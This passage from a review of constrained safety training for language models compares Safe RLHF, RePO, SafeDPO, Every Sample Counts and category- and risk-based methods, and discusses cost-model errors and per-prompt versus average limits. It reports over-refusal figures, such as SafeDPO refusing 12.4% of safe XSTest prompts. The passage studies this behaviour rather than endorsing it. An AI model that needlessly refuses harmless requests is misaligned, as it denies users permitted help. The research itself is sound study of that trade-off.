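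The objection is stronger when the cost model makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues' cost models agreed with human safety labels between 84.5% and 95.6% of the time. Suppose several safe answers each have a true cost of −1, but the cost model overestimates half of the costs by 2 and underestimates the rest by 2, giving estimates of 1 and −3. The estimates still average −1, so the errors cancel under an average limit. But C⁺ averages 0.5, so RePO's λ keeps rising although every answer is safe, and training steers the model away from the answers whose costs were overestimated.

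Pandit and colleagues found signs of such errors in the Safe RLHF cost model. It rated one answer as unsafe even though the answer was a refusal that included a warning that social engineering was dangerous and unethical. They attribute some of these errors to words such as "dangerous" and others to the training method. When the cost model compares two harmless answers, it has to give one a higher cost, which can push that cost above zero. These comparisons can outnumber the safety labels, since five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five labels.

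In a larger test, Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 as safe, while their own rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those 786 ratings. But in Peng and colleagues' tests, a Safe RLHF cost model rated more than 90% of such answers as safe. The choice of prompts, or how Pandit and colleagues converted the scores, may explain part of this difference.

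If the cost model rates even a refusal as harmful, a prompt may have no answer that meets the limit. The prompt is then an infeasible state, and λ rises until it reaches its cap. A better cost model or some tolerance for isolated violations would help. Neither kind of limit protects against the opposite error, where the cost model rates a harmful answer as safe.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model gave the less harmful answer 677 times and Safe RLHF's model 455 times, with 40 ties. But they changed both the cost model and the penalty, so it is unclear which change was responsible for the difference. They did not compare their method with RePO.

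### Needless refusals

A model can also meet a limit on every answer by refusing too much. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict limit that Dai and colleagues first wrote down, but need neither a cost model nor a growing penalty. They start with pairs of answers in which people have marked the more helpful answer and labelled each one as safe or unsafe. The program then changes the pairs as follows:

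- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If only the other answer is safe, the program reverses the preference.
- If both answers are unsafe, it discards the pair.

The language model then learns directly from these pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy for this training gives unsafe answers zero probability, provided the starting model has some minimum chance of answering each prompt safely. They consider this a mild assumption because refusing is always possible. As with RePO, finite training only approaches this policy, and the data contain only some of the unsafe answers a model could give.

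The method was tested on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game.

| Method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more safe prompts. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and on how often people send each kind of prompt.

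An automatic judge produced these figures, and human raters found a much smaller difference on 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They gave SafeDPO a safety score of 94.3% and Safe RLHF 93.2%, and rated the two almost equally helpful. GPT-4 had rated all of SafeDPO's answers to that dataset's test prompts as safe. A score of 100% from an automatic judge is therefore weak evidence that a model meets the limit on every answer.

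*Every Sample Counts* limits needless refusals directly. It requires the probability of refusal to be above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each harmless prompt. The method can also relax the limit for individual examples, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. This addresses part of the brittleness objection, because one mislabelled or very difficult example no longer has to dominate training.

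In a safety experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the version of the method without relaxation refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Methods with an average limit reached the same refusal rate, but their win rate fell by 9%. In the worst 5% of cases, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. On a different set of test prompts, however, only 96% of the answers were harmless. Each multiplier belongs to a training example, so the method has no separate control over a new prompt.

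### Other alternatives to an average limit

A compromise is to set limits for groups of prompts. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) use a separate limit and an adjustable safety margin for each category of harm. They argue that a model can look safe on average and still be relatively unsafe in a few categories. Violations are easier to measure for a category than for a single prompt because a category has far more data, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the same category.

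*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains on the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total, and lets the user change that fraction without retraining. This reduces averaging but does not remove it. If the fraction is the worst 5% of answers to all prompts together, a prompt that accounts for 0.1% of answers makes up at most a fiftieth of that 5%.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained model's distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The trained model may not exceed any cost level more often than the reference model does, so many safe answers cannot make up for a few very harmful ones. But if the reference model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the trained model may do so too, and those answers could all be to the same few prompts.

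*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used in training to meet all the harmlessness limits. This includes the slightly altered policies that the program tries in order to estimate which changes would help. The guarantee covers every policy, which is different from covering every prompt.

By late 2026, researchers had several practical ways to train against violations on individual prompts. On small models, these methods often produced fewer harmful answers than a limit on the average across prompts. None of them guarantees a safe answer to every prompt a user might write. Their proofs depend on exact optimisation or correct safety labels, and training can include only a tiny share of possible prompts.
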